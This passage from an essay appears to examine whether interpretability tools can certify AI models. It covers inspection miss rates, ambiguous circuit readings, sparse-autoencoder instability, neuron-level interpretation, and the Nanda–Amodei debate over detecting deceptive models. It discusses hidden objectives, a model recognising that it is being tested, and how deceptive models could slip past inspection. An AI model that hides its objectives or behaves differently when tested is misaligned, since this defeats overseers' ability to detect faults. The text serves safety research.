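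### The same premise one level up

An inspection is a classifier whose inputs are models. Its miss rate is measured on a sample of models and applies to a new model only if that model comes from the same distribution. Certifying that a network behaves predictably on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires showing that the inspection behaves predictably on unfamiliar networks. A second inspection could check whether the first still works, but its miss rate would also come from older models. Developers most want to certify the newest model, which is likely to differ in ability from all the models used to test the inspection.

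Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many current claims don't meet this standard. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may have different effects on similar inputs. Several features can also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

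A machine-checked proof is the cleanest way to end the regress. A bound that holds for any setting of the weights has no miss rate, so π becomes irrelevant. But a proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for a hidden objective. The formal work on language-model features in 2026 also covered only one layer and a small region of inputs at a time.

Validation on known cases is more flexible, because it works for any fault that researchers can plant. It still assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but researchers can test that assumption by planting faults with increasingly realistic methods and measuring how the detection rate changes. If the rate stayed level, extending it to natural faults would be more credible, but in the limited evidence so far it falls.

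With a narrower premise, the inspector can collect the evidence from the model itself. To show with 95% confidence that suppressing one feature changes fewer than 0.086% of outputs, a developer needs to test 3,500 outputs and find that none change. Outputs are much easier to generate than the 3,500 faulty models otherwise needed, and for now this looks like the most practical option. The inspector still has to show that the feature is labeled correctly and that no other part of the network has the same function.

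### Thousands of readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for a good interpretation of a network allow only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit.

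They first looked for parts of the network that still computed XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 complete readings in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the formula's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so even this demanding causal test could not determine which formula the network used.

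The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by the second method rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

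Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Choosing the simplest reading still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter standards that would also account for the parts of the network a reading leaves out, as pessimal ablation does.

How much it matters that several readings can fit the same network depends on the premise. A description-length bound needs only one short description that computes the same function as the network, so having thousands of correct readings to choose from is harmless. For stability under shift, rival readings are a serious problem, as the counting and nesting rules showed. The absence of a hidden objective is the hardest premise to certify, because a complete explanation of the observed behaviour without a hidden objective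 doesn't rule out an equally good explanation with one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. The XOR results are compatible with this, since fit can be well defined even when thousands of explanations fit perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the field can succeed only if a further conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is true.

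### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back out each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's.

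Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor using the second autoencoder would have had no single feature for those citations, though the information might have been spread over several others. Whether an auditor finds a concept such as sabotage could similarly depend on the random seed.

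Training several autoencoders would help, but as Paulo and Belrose added more, the number of features unique to one of them fell only slowly, and the trend suggested that some would always remain. Larger autoencoders agreed less, while longer training increased agreement. An older design, which penalises the total activation of the features, was more stable than the newer one they mainly studied, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement between small autoencoders of that kind. The instability therefore depends partly on the design, but it has not gone away. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

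Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders after limited results in safety applications. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a survey of the field for general readers, says that such feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods on tasks like lie detection.

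In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to choosing problems that bear directly on safety and measuring progress on test tasks. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cited Anthropic's work on how a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. He had also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". This shift suits the error budget because researchers can measure a probe's miss rate on labelled examples, but it doesn't help with faults for which nobody has labels.

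Others still defend the older goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match networks more rigorously, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening.

### The return to neurons

The strongest challenge to this pessimistic evidence is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong and that people can now understand most neurons directly.

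His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines. He also describes neurons in language models that pick up related meanings during training. One responded at first to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". As *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains, such a neuron looks like a jumble only to someone who expects its meaning to match a human category.

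Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that nearly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work valuable but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

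Two more technical studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, found that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable units of computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

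If these results hold up, they remove one obstacle to a certificate, because a network's neurons are the same for every inspector, whereas an autoencoder's features depend on how someone trained it. But using neurons doesn't make a reading unique, since the XOR readings were already in terms of individual neurons.

The share of readable neurons is also not a miss rate. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2% were unexplained, that would be 40,000 poles. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so an inspector could read every neuron correctly and still miss a dangerous combination.

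### Whether high reliability is attainable

Nanda's May 2025 essay is the best-known case against expecting inspection to provide strong assurance. He used to think inspection was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. His reasoning was that a deceptive model can easily fake its behaviour, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. He now expects no current line of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems.

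Nanda thinks people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply it to interpretability. Even if models never hide their thoughts, the tools make errors, and superposition makes their results hard to interpret. The hardest task is proving a negative, and Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%.

One commenter on Nanda's essay answered this by suggesting that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit in it. This would remove the disagreement term from the approximation inequality, because the description would replace the model. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A third objected that the exact values of the activations could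 carry information missing from the explanation, so the part people think they understand might still contain something harmful.

Nanda is not very confident in his forecast. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, for example by inspecting every feature in detail. He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. If one inspection were the only safeguard, showing that it met this standard would take about 3,000 test models with no miss.

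Amodei's essay, published a month before Nanda's, is much more hopeful. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and teams of auditors had used interpretability productively in a game with a planted fault. He saw a realistic path to an "MRI for AI" and would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. He also worried that very powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features would be at most about 3% of them.

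Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda first presented his essay as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. Amodei wants a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Nanda accepts that inspection can raise the chance of finding problems and doubts only that it can make finding them nearly certain. They do disagree about how much the tools are likely to improve.

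Nanda's later statements are consistent with his essay. In the 80,000 Hours interview, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either. He added that this was no reason to give up on the field. He found Cammarata's results interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose.

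Since 2025, Anthropic has built tools that are a partial step towards Amodei's scan. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes natural language autoencoders, which pair the activation verbalizer with a second network that tries to rebuild the original activations from the verbalizer's text. Anthropic trains the two together to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the text showed signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of these evaluations, the model itself almost never mentioned a test. But the training rewards text from which the activations can be rebuilt, whether or not the text is true, and the miss rate is unknown here too.

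Amodei also set a nearer target, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A scan that missed just under half of all problems could meet that target as worded. If its false-alarm rate were 5%, a clean result would reduce a 10% chance of a false premise to about 5.5%.
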